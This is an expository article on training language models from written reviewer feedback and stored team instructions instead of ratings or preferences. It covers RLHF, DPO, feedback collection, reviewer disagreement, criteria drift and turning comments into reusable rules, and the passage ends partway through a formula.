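# Training AI systems from written feedback and team instructions instead of ratings

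## Ratings, reasons and stored instructions

Companies that build language models, and teams that use them, correct the models by having people review the models' outputs. Reviewers usually give a short verdict, either a *rating* (a number or a thumbs up or down for one output) or a *pairwise preference* (a choice of the better of two outputs). Neither includes a reason. In *written feedback*, the reviewer explains in ordinary language what is wrong or right with an output, and why. A team can keep this feedback as a *stored instruction*, a written rule that the team applies to later work.

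Written reasons matter most when a team wants something beyond general correctness, such as figures from a particular source or a certain way of addressing customers. Such a *team standard* is often unwritten and known only to the people who enforce it, so a model can't look it up, and a thumbs down does little to convey it.

### Training from ratings and preferences

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set out its three steps. First, the developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, which changes its *weights*, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Next, human reviewers compare the model's outputs, and the developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which reads a prompt and an answer and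 returns a score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, using the reward model's scores in place of human reviews.

Developers prefer comparisons to scores because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, a rater may be unsure whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is better. Some collection forms offer up to eight levels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, however, developers commonly reduce these replies to a binary signal before training.

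A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns these choices into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a reviewer prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. For each recorded pair, with winner W and loser L, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(W) − r(L)), which shrinks as the winner's score pulls ahead. Only the gap counts. Add a hundred points to both scores and the loss stays the same, so a reward model gives no absolute measure of quality. The winning answer may itself be wrong, as Lambert points out, and merely less wrong than the other.

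The standard objective for reinforcement learning against those scores subtracts a penalty, weighted by a factor β, for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data. Training too hard against it leads to *over-optimization*, where the scores rise while real quality falls. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, produced a stark gap between score and quality by swapping winner and loser in half of a training set. Reward models trained on that data then picked the best of up to 64 candidate answers. Their scores for the picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but a reward model trained on the intact data rated the picks no better than random ones.

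Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does away with the separate reward model. Its starting point is a known solution: the model that best satisfies the objective with the drift penalty takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales. Read backwards, this gives the reward of an answer as β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so the shared term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

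loss = −log σ( β log[p(W) / p₀(W)] − β log[p(L) / p₀(L)] )

p is the probability under the model in training, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Each update makes W more likely and L less likely, and the update is largest for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. DPO is far simpler to run than RLHF, but it learns from the same record of which answer won.

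### What a preference leaves out

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a comparison conveys "at most a single bit of information", which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In their example, a robot arm should learn to pick up a box big enough for toys. In every training pair, the annotator sees a large red box and a small blue one and prefers the large one. A reward model that uses only color makes no mistakes on this data, but it then favors a small red box over a large blue one. If the annotator had added "because it picks up the large box", the ambiguity would have disappeared. Reward models for text take similar shortcuts. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) lists several, including that they often favor longer answers that are no more helpful.

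Suppose that exactly one of eight known features decides which answer is better. A reviewer can name that feature in one comment, but finding it from ratings alone takes three comparisons. In the first pair, answer A is better on features 1 to 4 and answer B on features 5 to 8. If the reviewer picks A, features 5 to 8 are ruled out. A second pair that sets features 1 and 2 against 3 and 4 halves the list again, and a third leaves one feature. Fewer comparisons cannot guarantee finding the feature, because two choices distinguish only four cases.

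A three-to-one saving is modest, and it grows slowly, since a thousand candidate features would require only ten perfect comparisons. But the calculation favors comparisons because it assumes a complete list of features, pairs that separate them cleanly, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes. Ordinary training pairs come from a model's own outputs, where features tend to occur together. If two features always coincide, as size and color did for the robot, no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

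Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) stated the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. They measure difficulty as, roughly, the longest sequence of attempts in which the reward of each attempt is still uncertain after feedback on the earlier ones. In one of their cases, a solver has to find a hidden sequence of correct reasoning steps, with a fixed number of options at each step. The last column applies their formulas to five steps with ten options each, ignoring constant factors.

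| What the feedback contains | How difficulty grows | 10 options, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is correct (a reward) | options to the power of steps | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | options × steps | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | steps | 5 |
| The full correct sequence | constant | 1 |

The top row describes an all-or-nothing reward, which gives four correct steps out of five the same zero as none. A reviewer who compared two partly correct attempts and preferred the one with more correct steps would provide more information than this reward, so the table overstates the case against pairwise preferences. The guarantees that Xu and colleagues prove for their learning algorithm require that the learner can tell which explanations fit a comment and that the comments are unbiased, meaning that the true explanation fits them best on average.

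Real comments often do not meet that standard. Wu asked 50 online participants to choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. In 200 trials, Wu secretly swapped the answers, so participants were asked to justify the one they had rejected. They did not notice in 91% of those trials. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. A team that stored this reason would have kept a rule based on the answer its reviewer had rejected.

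People also comment on things they cannot see. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, retrained small models each night on the attempts that users' reactions marked as successes. In a customer-service test where the simulated customers could not check whether the agent had done the job, 80% of the attempts selected for retraining were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. People also give accurate but incomplete comments, mentioning one fault when there were three. Hwang and colleagues got better reward models with reasons than without, but they still keep the pairwise choice alongside the reason because language alone is often too vague to determine what the person wants.

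### A data team's comment

An invented example makes these difficulties concrete. A company's data team uses a language model to write SQL, the language for querying databases. Somebody asks for a revenue report, the model writes a query, and the team's reviewer rejects it with this comment:

> "Use the certified revenue view, not the raw orders table. And this report is for Q3."

A view is a saved query that behaves like a table, and "certified" means that the team has checked this one and treats its figures as official. The sentence about the view is a standing rule, while the sentence about Q3 is a correction that applies only to this report. The wording doesn't mark the difference, but a colleague would recognize it immediately because they would know that a certified view stays in use after the quarter ends.

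The two differ in *scope*, the set of situations in which an instruction should apply. If the team stores "reports are for Q3" as a rule, every report from the next quarter on will cover the wrong months. This is *overgeneralization*, the use of an instruction outside its scope. The opposite mistake is to treat the instruction about the view as a one-off too, so that the reviewer has to write the same comment again next week. Even the standing rule has limits that the reviewer left out. For example, an analyst counting cancelled orders may need the raw table.

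A thumbs down on the same query would record that something was wrong, but not whether it was the table, the quarter, or something else. A pairwise preference would be little better, because the corrected query differs from the rejected one in both table and quarter. A reward model could just as easily learn to favor Q3 as the new table.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method based on the observation that parts of one message can differ in scope. A model splits each message into its components and checks each against the original request. Requirements that every valid answer must meet become default behavior, optional refinements stay conditional, and the model learns nothing from unrelated or unclear remarks. The data team's comment is hard to sort this way. The Q3 sentence is a requirement if the request named the quarter, but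 the certified view is probably an optional refinement, because a plain request for revenue figures doesn't call for it. Knowing whether a correction was necessary for one task doesn't settle whether it should apply to later ones.

### Where a written reason can act

A written reason can change a model's behavior through the model's context, its weights, or the judge or reward model that scores its outputs.

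The *context* is the text that a model receives when it runs. The data team can add a line there ("for revenue, query the certified view"), and it takes effect with the next query, without any training. Deleting the line undoes it just as fast. However, the model has to process the line on every run, and instructions compete for limited space. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues ran a small model through 109 tasks in four environments. Keeping records of its earlier attempts in context raised its success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and updating the weights as well brought it to 51.6%. Those records were raw transcripts and outcomes, so the result supports using the context but doesn't show how effective written rules would be there. Text can also lose useful information when a system rewrites it automatically. In *When Does Continual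 Learning Require Learning* (2026), a method that evolves a model's instructions improved accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the method moved on to biology.

The *judge* is whatever scores the outputs. It may be a reward model or an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's work, often against a *rubric*, a list of written criteria. One criterion might be "Revenue figures come from the certified view," which the judge can apply to thousands of queries that no reviewer will read. Someone still has to check that the judge grades as the expert would. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), an expert labeled 100 examples by hand to test the judge before its scores were used as a reward. Written reasons can also improve a learned grader. *Efficiently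 Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) takes this approach, though the "expert" writing out its reasoning was a stronger AI model. Editing a rubric is easy, but undoing its effects may not be, because a model already trained against the old criteria keeps what it learned from them.

Training the lesson into the model's *weights* frees space in the context. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, supply comments during training and withhold them afterwards, reasoning that users want a good answer on the first try. One of their methods is a form of *distillation*, in which the model learns to produce without the comment what it produced after reading it. Training costs more than adding a line to the instructions, and an update that helps one task can hurt another. It also changes the model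 that people have tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats this as a greater loss than the computing bill, because every benchmark report, security review and outside sign-off refers to one specific version of the weights. The lesson is also harder to remove, since the weights contain no line to delete. The data team could restore an earlier copy of the model, but it would lose everything else the model had learned since. Training is therefore a poor choice for a rule about a database view that somebody may rename next spring.

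### From comparisons to verbal reinforcement learning

Training from written feedback has developed alongside preference training for most of its history. Christiano and colleagues trained agents from human comparisons in 2017, and by 2019 Hancock and colleagues had a chatbot that drew new training examples from its own conversations. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) traces this line of work on free-text comments. In 2022, the year of InstructGPT, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues fine-tuned a model on revisions guided by 100 human comments in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI had models evaluate outputs against written principles. Shinn and colleagues coined the term "verbal reinforcement learning" in 2023 for agents that write down lessons from their failures and read them before the next attempt. In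 *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) broadened the term to cover any method in which verbal feedback shapes what a model does. Theirs was the first survey of the field, which had grown from a handful of papers in early 2020 to several hundred. They sort the methods by whether the feedback takes effect when someone defines the task, while the model runs, or during training. Feedback stored in context mostly takes effect while the model runs, and feedback that changes the weights mostly does so during training. Judges and reward functions span task definition and training. The survey describes preferences as the "maximal compression" of a verbal judgment into a single number. It also notes that the field lacks, among other things, formal guarantees about when verbal feedback is worth the resources it requires, and Tayal and colleagues expect the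 bottleneck to move from producing feedback to verifying it.

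## Collecting reasons from reviewers

Many teams already have written reasons, because editors, teachers and managers comment on drafts as part of their ordinary work. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draft criteria from a collection of such comments, each stored with the document and the passage it refers to. To test how much of the reviewers' judgment the criteria captured, the researchers had a model predict the comments on unseen documents and an LLM judge score the predictions from 0 to 10. On the two tasks with real accumulated comments, the criteria raised the average score from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. The gain for research proposals is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

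Old comments cost nothing to collect, but they are incomplete. Reviewers wrote them for authors who shared their background and could ask what they meant, so the comments may leave out explanations that other readers need. A passage without a comment may be good, or the reviewer may have skipped it.

### Marks, checkboxes and free text

When a team collects new feedback, it can ask reviewers to mark the passage they object to, so nobody has to guess what a comment refers to. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators highlight what they liked and disliked in long answers based on a source document. On average, the annotators marked almost five disliked passages per answer and one liked passage for every two answers. Marking is awkward when the fault is an omission, such as a date filter missing from a query.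 CH-Wang and colleagues also suspect the method may not carry over to code.

Their annotators explained most highlights by ticking boxes. The list came from a pilot study in which three people gave reasons in their own words, which the researchers grouped into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. The list includes "It's too wordy" and "It credits the wrong source for a claim." An "Other" box took free text. Ticking is quick and makes reasons easy to count, and because of the pilot, the list covered faults people had noticed. But a ticked box is generic, so a model could learn from "wrong source" that a query used the wrong table, though not which view the data team wanted.

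Reviewers can state their view in free text. Databricks' *Align judges with humans*, a guide for the data company's customers, has experts correct an LLM judge's ratings and add a rationale to each. It recommends 50 to 100 examples, at least 30% of them negative, and several experts. Keeping a score beside the text also lets the team check any rule it draws from the reasons, since the rule should reproduce the scores. The weakness is that people write little. The guide asks for detailed explanations, yet one of its own sample rationales is only "Missing key product features".

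Reviewers can also write notes while they read, without scoring anything. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025) describes a tool that keeps these notes from one run to the next and passes them to a model that proposes a better prompt. In the paper's example, an analyst wants to know how comfortable patients feel talking to their doctors, but the model has rated their physical pain. The analyst writes in a note that the rating should concern behavior, "not about the physical symptoms per se".

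Asking reviewers for reasons adds fairly little work. In 2007, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko had annotators who were sorting texts into categories also highlight the evidence for each label. CH-Wang and colleagues cite them as finding that this added little burden, presumably because an annotator has to find a reason before choosing a label anyway. In their own study, CH-Wang and colleagues found that asking for reasons took about 9% longer than asking only for a choice between two answers. Both results rest mainly on highlighting and ticking, which are faster than writing a full explanation.

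Reading the outputs takes reviewers more effort than writing reasons. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that gives teaching advice. The team asked experts to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a justification. This proved so tedious that the developers took over the evaluation. A team in that position might save its experts more work by showing them fewer, better-chosen outputs than by no longer asking for reasons.

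### Inferring reasons from edits

A user who corrects a draft before sending it provides feedback without extra effort. The edit shows what to do instead, but not why. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task called PRELUDE to study whether a model could work out the reason. In each round, a user supplies a document, the model writes a summary or an email from it, and the user edits the result to fit a preference that the model cannot see. The goal is to keep total editing low, measured by the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the edited version.

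Their method, CIPHER, leaves the model's weights alone and builds up a written history. A round goes like this:

1. CIPHER finds the past documents most similar to the new one (one or five, depending on the version).
2. If there are several, the language model merges the preferences stored with them into a single description.
3. The model writes its draft with that description in its context.
4. The user edits the draft, or leaves it alone.
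5. After a very small edit, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. After a larger one, the model infers a preference that would explain the edit, and CIPHER stores that.

GPT-4 simulated the user for 200 rounds, with a different hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for news. Compared with a model that learned nothing, the best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. A model that received the true preferences reduced it by 86% and 94%, so CIPHER achieved less than half of the possible reduction for summaries.

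The search for similar documents mattered a good deal. Two simpler methods inferred one preference and applied it to every document. They helped with emails but overgeneralized on summaries, where they caused 20% and 35% more editing than no learning.

Gao and colleagues also had three people edit CIPHER's summaries, but told them which preferences to follow. The check therefore did not show whether CIPHER could discover a person's own preferences.

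Later, *PREDICT* (2024) replaced the hidden preferences with a new set, called PLUME, that includes such demands as archaic language. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) infers preferences from texts that users wrote, so an existing draft cannot influence what they ask for. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, a team that includes two of PRELUDE's authors, point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) that one edit provides a text to imitate, a pairwise preference for the new version over the old, and a cost. In tests that again used simulated users, combining these signals worked better than using any one of them.

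Real users were harder to learn from. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people. With the simulated user, inferring preferences helped after a single edit. With people, showing the model their past edits did not significantly improve results. A running list of inferred preferences appeared to help, but only eight people tested it, and all of them seemed to be simply cutting sentences, possibly from fatigue. Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method was worth the extra computation. Their study left out the search for similar documents, so it did not test CIPHER directly.

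The inferred reasons lacked detail. The model correctly recorded that a user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it recorded neither the old length nor the new one, and later summaries got no shorter. It also rarely recorded which parts the user had removed, or why. If users added a one-line explanation beside each edit, the model would not have to infer this information.

### What a usable reason contains

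A usable reason covers what the reviewer saw, which standard it breaks, when that standard applies, and what to do instead. Suppose the data team's reviewer rejects another query with this comment:

> "The revenue number is wrong again."

That may be true, but neither a model nor a new colleague could act on it. A usable version would be:

> "This query adds up the raw orders table, which still includes refunded orders. Query the certified revenue view instead, because our reported revenue has to match it. This applies to every revenue report, but not to counts of cancelled orders, which need the raw table."

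Anyone can check the first sentence against the query. The standard is now explicit, so a colleague who thinks it is outdated can object. The third sentence limits the comment's scope, which also marks it as a standing rule instead of a correction to one report.

Yoshida and colleagues use a similar format for the criteria they extract from comments. Each criterion includes the conditions for raising a concern, the concern itself, how specific to be about it, boundaries with neighboring criteria, and examples. The data team could add an example without extra work by keeping the rejected query with the comment.

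Few reviewers will write all this unprompted, but they can fill in what is missing when asked a follow-up question. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) draws on several hundred hours of interviews in which experts discussed concrete AI outputs as well as abstract principles. The interviewers asked which cues had led to a judgment, what the expert was comparing the output with, and what would have changed the verdict. Asking the data team's reviewer "Would the raw table ever be right?" would bring out the exception for cancelled orders.

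### When reviewers disagree

Two reviewers can give different reasons for rejecting an output without disagreeing. CH-Wang and colleagues had four annotators work on the same 100 items. The annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but almost never marked the same passage for the same reason. Nobody had asked them to find every fault, so each might have accepted the others' marks. The simplest way to find out is to show reviewers each other's reasons.

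Some disagreement also comes from reviewers who are inconsistent with themselves. In *EngTrace* (2025), 15 engineering experts labeled every step of 300 AI answers and wrote a reason for each of the 1,042 labels marking a step incorrect. They also relabeled a few answers without seeing their earlier labels. On closely related measures, agreement on individual steps was 0.78 between experts and 0.83 between one expert's two passes. Blind adjudication then settled the 255 steps on which experts had disagreed. A team can do the same by hiding reviewers' names when settling disagreements, so that the most senior person's view is not automatically accepted.

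When a real disagreement remains, the written reasons often show that it is about where a rule applies. If a finance reviewer wants refunds subtracted and a sales reviewer wants them left in, they may be thinking of different reports. In that case, the team should store two rules with separate conditions. *T-FIX* (2025) allows for this by keeping expert criteria modular, so a team can swap them to suit the experts concerned without forcing a consensus. But if both reviewers mean the same report, storing both rules would leave the model to pick one, so somebody has to choose between them before the team stores either.

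A meeting can help with that decision if there is something concrete to discuss. The chatbot team that Szymanski and colleagues observed held three 90-minute workshops with two experts each. The experts edited a draft list of criteria, then compared their opinions of chatbot answers with an LLM judge's scores and clarified the wording where the two differed. But they couldn't immediately see how new wording changed the scores, and their edits stayed minor. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) also starts from an existing rubric. A model keeps each criterion or strengthens it with the experts' critiques, and adds a new one only where the critiques cover something the rubric doesn't.

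Giving reviewers a draft saves time, but it may also steer them. The experts in *T-FIX* left about 90% of the criteria on their starting list unchanged, which could mean that the list was good or that accepting it was easier than rewriting it.

### Criteria drift

Even a standard that everyone has accepted may change once people start using it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this *criteria drift*. They watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a model's outputs and checks automatic graders against the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Most worked on a task in which a model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they revised those criteria as they graded.

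Some participants saw new kinds of faults and wanted to add criteria. Others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants began by rejecting any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after more grading, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of them also admitted to giving bad grades to outputs that seemed fine, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

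Drift can be a form of learning, as when a reviewer notices a fault that nobody had foreseen. It can also mean lowering the standard, as when the two participants relaxed their rule from "all" to "most" after watching the model break it. A team that records why a criterion changed can later tell which of these happened.

The study was small, but later ones support parts of it. In the user study of *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler*, ten people moved back and forth between refining their instructions and revising their goals as they discovered what the model could do. By contrast, participants in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), whose tool derives scoring criteria from the records users want to score, readily accepted the criteria, seldom deleted any, and relied on them in later refinements. Their early approval doesn't rule out later changes, since all but one of the EvalGen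 users were also pleased with the suggested criteria at first.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025; *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*) measured change over a longer period. They had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two ratings agreed only moderately, and an individual's score had to move by 4.4 points on a ten-point scale before the change clearly exceeded noise. The weight researchers gave to originality, clarity and other criteria did not change significantly.

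Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI judge to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas for the second round. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the unchanged idea's score rose by 0.44, so the new ideas showed no gain relative to it. The 0.44 rise was not statistically significant, so the study is better evidence that scores are noisy than that standards shifted steadily. Both possibilities are reasons to store criteria rather than scores.

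Hidden repeats can help separate noise from drift. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, hid 80 repeated items in the labeling work of two annotators. They gave the same label again to 61 and 67 of them. One annotator switched to the label "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like noise. The other used it for 5.6% of the items from 2026 in one batch and 10.0% in the next, labeled on a different day, which could be drift.

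Teams should collect reasons while reviewers are looking at outputs, and treat the first batch as provisional. One EvalGen participant advised, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first". None of these studies measured whether rules written after such a reading produce better outputs than rules written beforehand, but the reading takes little time. When a criterion changes, reviewers should go back over the outputs they graded under the old one, because those grades reflect a standard the team has dropped. Repeating a few items in each later round would show whether the reviewers still judge as they did when they wrote the rule.

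## Turning comments into reusable instructions

A comment describes one output, while a stored instruction has to work on outputs that don't exist yet. To get from one to the other, a team splits the comment into single requirements, decides which of them will apply again, states their conditions and exceptions, merges the result with the rules it already has, and tests the draft. The data team's comment is short enough to convert by hand:

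> "Use the certified revenue view, not the raw orders table. And this report is for Q3."

### Converting one comment by hand

The comment contains two requirements, one about the data source and one about the quarter. Splitting it at every clause would produce a third, "don't use the raw orders table", which would do harm on its own because it no longer mentions revenue and would also stop an analyst from using that table to count cancelled orders. The team should separate only the parts that it could keep or drop independently.

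The team can decide which parts of a comment will apply again by imagining the next request of the same kind. A revenue report for Q4 will need the certified view but not the Q3 dates, so the team stores the part about the view and corrects the quarter only in this query. Corrections that aren't stored may still be worth counting. If reviewers have to correct the quarter every few weeks, the model is probably not checking dates against the request, and the team could store a rule to do so.

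A model that drafts the rule has to guess its conditions and exceptions, which the comment leaves out, so the reviewer should confirm them. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, a guide to OpenAI's coding tool, advises teams to give a safe alternative along with the thing to avoid. It also recommends describing outcomes instead of function names that may change. By the same logic, "the certified revenue view" is better wording than the view's current name in the database, provided the model can look up which view is certified. The draft might read:

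> "For any query that reports revenue, use the certified revenue view, because the raw orders table still includes refunded orders. To count cancelled orders, use the raw table."

Next, the team compares the draft with its existing rules. Qodo, a company that sells AI code review, recommends merging two rules if they express the same requirement. If one contains the other, the team keeps the narrow rule and adjusts the broad one. If obeying one means breaking the other, a person has to decide which one the organization wants. An older rule such as "Never query raw tables" would require that decision, because nobody could count cancelled orders without breaking either that rule or the draft.

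Software can do part of the merging. When Qodo's system finds a possible new rule, it compares it with the most similar existing ones and either adds it or skips it as already covered. The company has also designed an option, not yet switched on, that generalizes an existing rule to cover the new case. It can widen a rule's scope but never narrow it, so a merge can't weaken a standard unnoticed. For the data team, however, a rule that widened unnoticed would be the greater danger.

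Finally, the team tests the draft. Srikanth suggests trying a change that should trigger the rule, a safe counterexample, and an unrelated change. The data team could ask the model for revenue by region, a count of cancelled orders, and a list of customers with missing phone numbers. Only the revenue query should use the certified view.

When turning comments into rules, it is easy to leave out counterexamples, cases where a rule should not apply. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes Kleene, a code reviewer that the Japanese company GA technologies built for its own developers. Kleene's pipeline tests each draft rule on the change that prompted the original comment and on a newly generated example, then keeps the most general wording that passes both tests. Neither test includes a counterexample, so nothing in the process stops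 a rule from becoming too broad.

OpenAI included safe counterexamples in its own tests. With repository rules, its reviewer made 98% of the findings the rules required, compared with 58.3% for a baseline. Srikanth gives no comparable figure for false alarms, but warns that broad instructions "could easily create noise".

### Learning criteria from past comments

Converting a few comments by hand is practical, but converting the hundreds that a team may have in old drafts is not. Feedback-to-Rubrics, which Yoshida and colleagues at Sakana AI published in May 2026, automates most of the work. (Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method, extracts written principles from pairwise preferences instead.) Each criterion that Feedback-to-Rubrics produces has four parts: a condition, a concern, a boundary and examples. One criterion, learned from reviews of student research proposals, applies when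 a specific factual claim has no citation or concrete example. The concern, which the comment should point out, is the missing reference. The boundary excludes general introductory statements and passages whose only fault is unclear phrasing. One of the examples is the comment "Citation needed!"

The researchers refine the first rubric by testing how well a language model can use it to predict reviewers' comments. The model receives a document, a marked passage and the rubric, then writes a predicted comment and lists the criteria it used. An LLM judge scores the prediction out of 10 against the real comment and explains the score. Another model call then revises the rubric. It can add a criterion for a concern missing from the predictions, split one that is too broad, clarify a condition, or merge duplicates. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that led to the best predictions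 on a separate set of documents.

The revising model receives each mismatch together with the criteria that led to it, so it can identify which criterion to fix. When the researchers supplied the same information as separate lists, the average score fell from 4.93 to 4.78.

They tested the method on nine tasks. Two use comments from real reviewers, on research proposals and on essays by language learners. For the other seven, language models wrote both the documents and the comments. One of the seven covers medical chats, and the other six cover expert writing in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, education, health and materials science. The last column below is the average over those six.

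| What the model had when predicting | All nine tasks | Research proposals | Essays | Medical chats | Six expert domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 2.90 | 3.00 | 7.98 | 6.62 | 1.41 |
| Three similar past comments | 3.97 | 3.05 | 8.39 | 7.08 | 2.88 |
| Initial rubric | 4.66 | 3.21 | 8.54 | 6.72 | 3.91 |
| Refined rubric (full method) | 4.93 | 3.42 | 8.71 | 7.31 | 4.15 |

The overall average makes the method look more useful for real comments than it was. Nearly all of the improvement came from the six expert domains, where a model had generated the comments from a single rubric per domain, so the method had an existing rubric to recover. In cybersecurity, the score rose from 1.18 to 7.43. The medical comments also came from written criteria, but those criteria differed between chats, and the gain was only 0.69 points. The gain was 0.42 for research proposals and 0.73 for essays.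 The essay task left little room for improvement because the marked passages were short language errors that a model could mostly explain without a rubric. The proposal task left plenty of room, but it had only 118 training comments, all by one reviewer on seven proposals.

Some comments also contain nothing that a rubric could capture. One student listed the computing power needed for large datasets as a limitation. The reviewer pointed out that the method needed those resources for training but not for deployment, and asked whether that was actually an advantage. The predicted comment said only that acknowledging the constraint was relevant, and it scored 3. Knowing this reviewer's general standards would not have helped predict the objection, which depended on thinking through this proposal.

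For the six expert domains, Yoshida and colleagues could compare the learned rubrics with the reference rubrics behind the comments. An LLM judge scored how well each learned rubric covered the important reference criteria and how well it avoided excessive or inappropriate ones. Refinement raised the average coverage score from 8.07 to 9.24 out of 10 but lowered the score for avoiding unwanted criteria from 7.99 to 7.80. Health improved most, with coverage rising from 3.00 to 6.80. In cybersecurity, the initial rubric already covered almost everything, and refinement mainly added unwanted criteria. Overall agreement improved in four of the six domains.

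The learned rubrics also helped a model revise weak drafts. After three rounds of revision, drafts met 3.41 more reference criteria without a rubric, 4.03 more with the initial rubric, and 4.30 more with the refined one. Most of the rubrics' benefit again came from having written criteria at all, which is encouraging for teams that can't run ten rounds of refinement.

A person should still read the result. The citation criterion in the proposal rubric gives a comment telling the student "you are leaving the scope of augmenting medical image datasets" as an example of a missing reference, but that comment is about straying from the topic. A reader would notice this error in seconds, yet it appears in both the initial and refined rubrics.

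The tests also don't measure whether the model can decide when to comment, because it only receives passages on which the reviewer did comment. A criterion that would lead the model to object to half the sentences in a good proposal could still score well. To test for this, the data team would need to add queries that its reviewer had accepted without comment.

### Rules or the original comments

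Instead of writing rules, a team could show the model similar past comments. On average, the initial rubric scored 0.69 points higher than showing the model three past comments. With real reviewers' comments, its lead was only about 0.15 points on each task, and for medical chats the past comments did better.

Atlassian, which makes project management software, tried the approach with past comments on its customers' code. Its AI reviewer searched the same repository for similar earlier work and received the code changes and review comments from it. Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* reports that developers acted on 41.90% of the reviewer's comments when it had both, 36.86% when it had only the code changes, and 31.92% in the control group. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because it sets 875 runs where the system had found suitable history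 against 7,777 control runs, and code with a close precedent may be easier to review.

Past comments keep details that a summary might lose, and they contain nothing added by a model. They also keep details that should have been removed. If the data team's model retrieves the original comment for a Q4 report, it will have to infer that "this report is for Q3" no longer applies. Correcting a standard would also mean finding every old comment that expressed it. Extracting rules makes more sense for standards that the team expects to inspect and change, and linking each rule to its original comments would preserve the detail.

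### Learning which corrections to keep

Feedback-to-Rubrics learns from many comments together, so it can detect when a one-off remark doesn't help predict the others. A system that updates its instructions after every comment has to decide immediately whether that comment is a one-off. *Learning What to Keep* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SkillGrain to train a model to make that decision.

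The model receives five earlier texts by a user, the user's latest request, its own draft, and feedback on the draft. It divides the feedback into *atomic rules*, each a single requirement that someone could act on independently, and marks each one as transferable or not. A program adds the transferable rules to the user's stored instructions and discards the rest. In one example, the feedback was that an abstract was too brief and should use the terms "semantic content creation" and "data interlinking" more naturally. The model found three rules and marked only the request for more detail as transferable. The next piece of feedback asked only for better use of the term "microtasks", so the instructions stayed the same. C3PO instead trains a comment into the model's weights while trying to limit where it takes effect.

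During training, the model proposes several updates for the same feedback, and a formula scores each one:

score = v × (c + 2^(−n)) / (d + 1)

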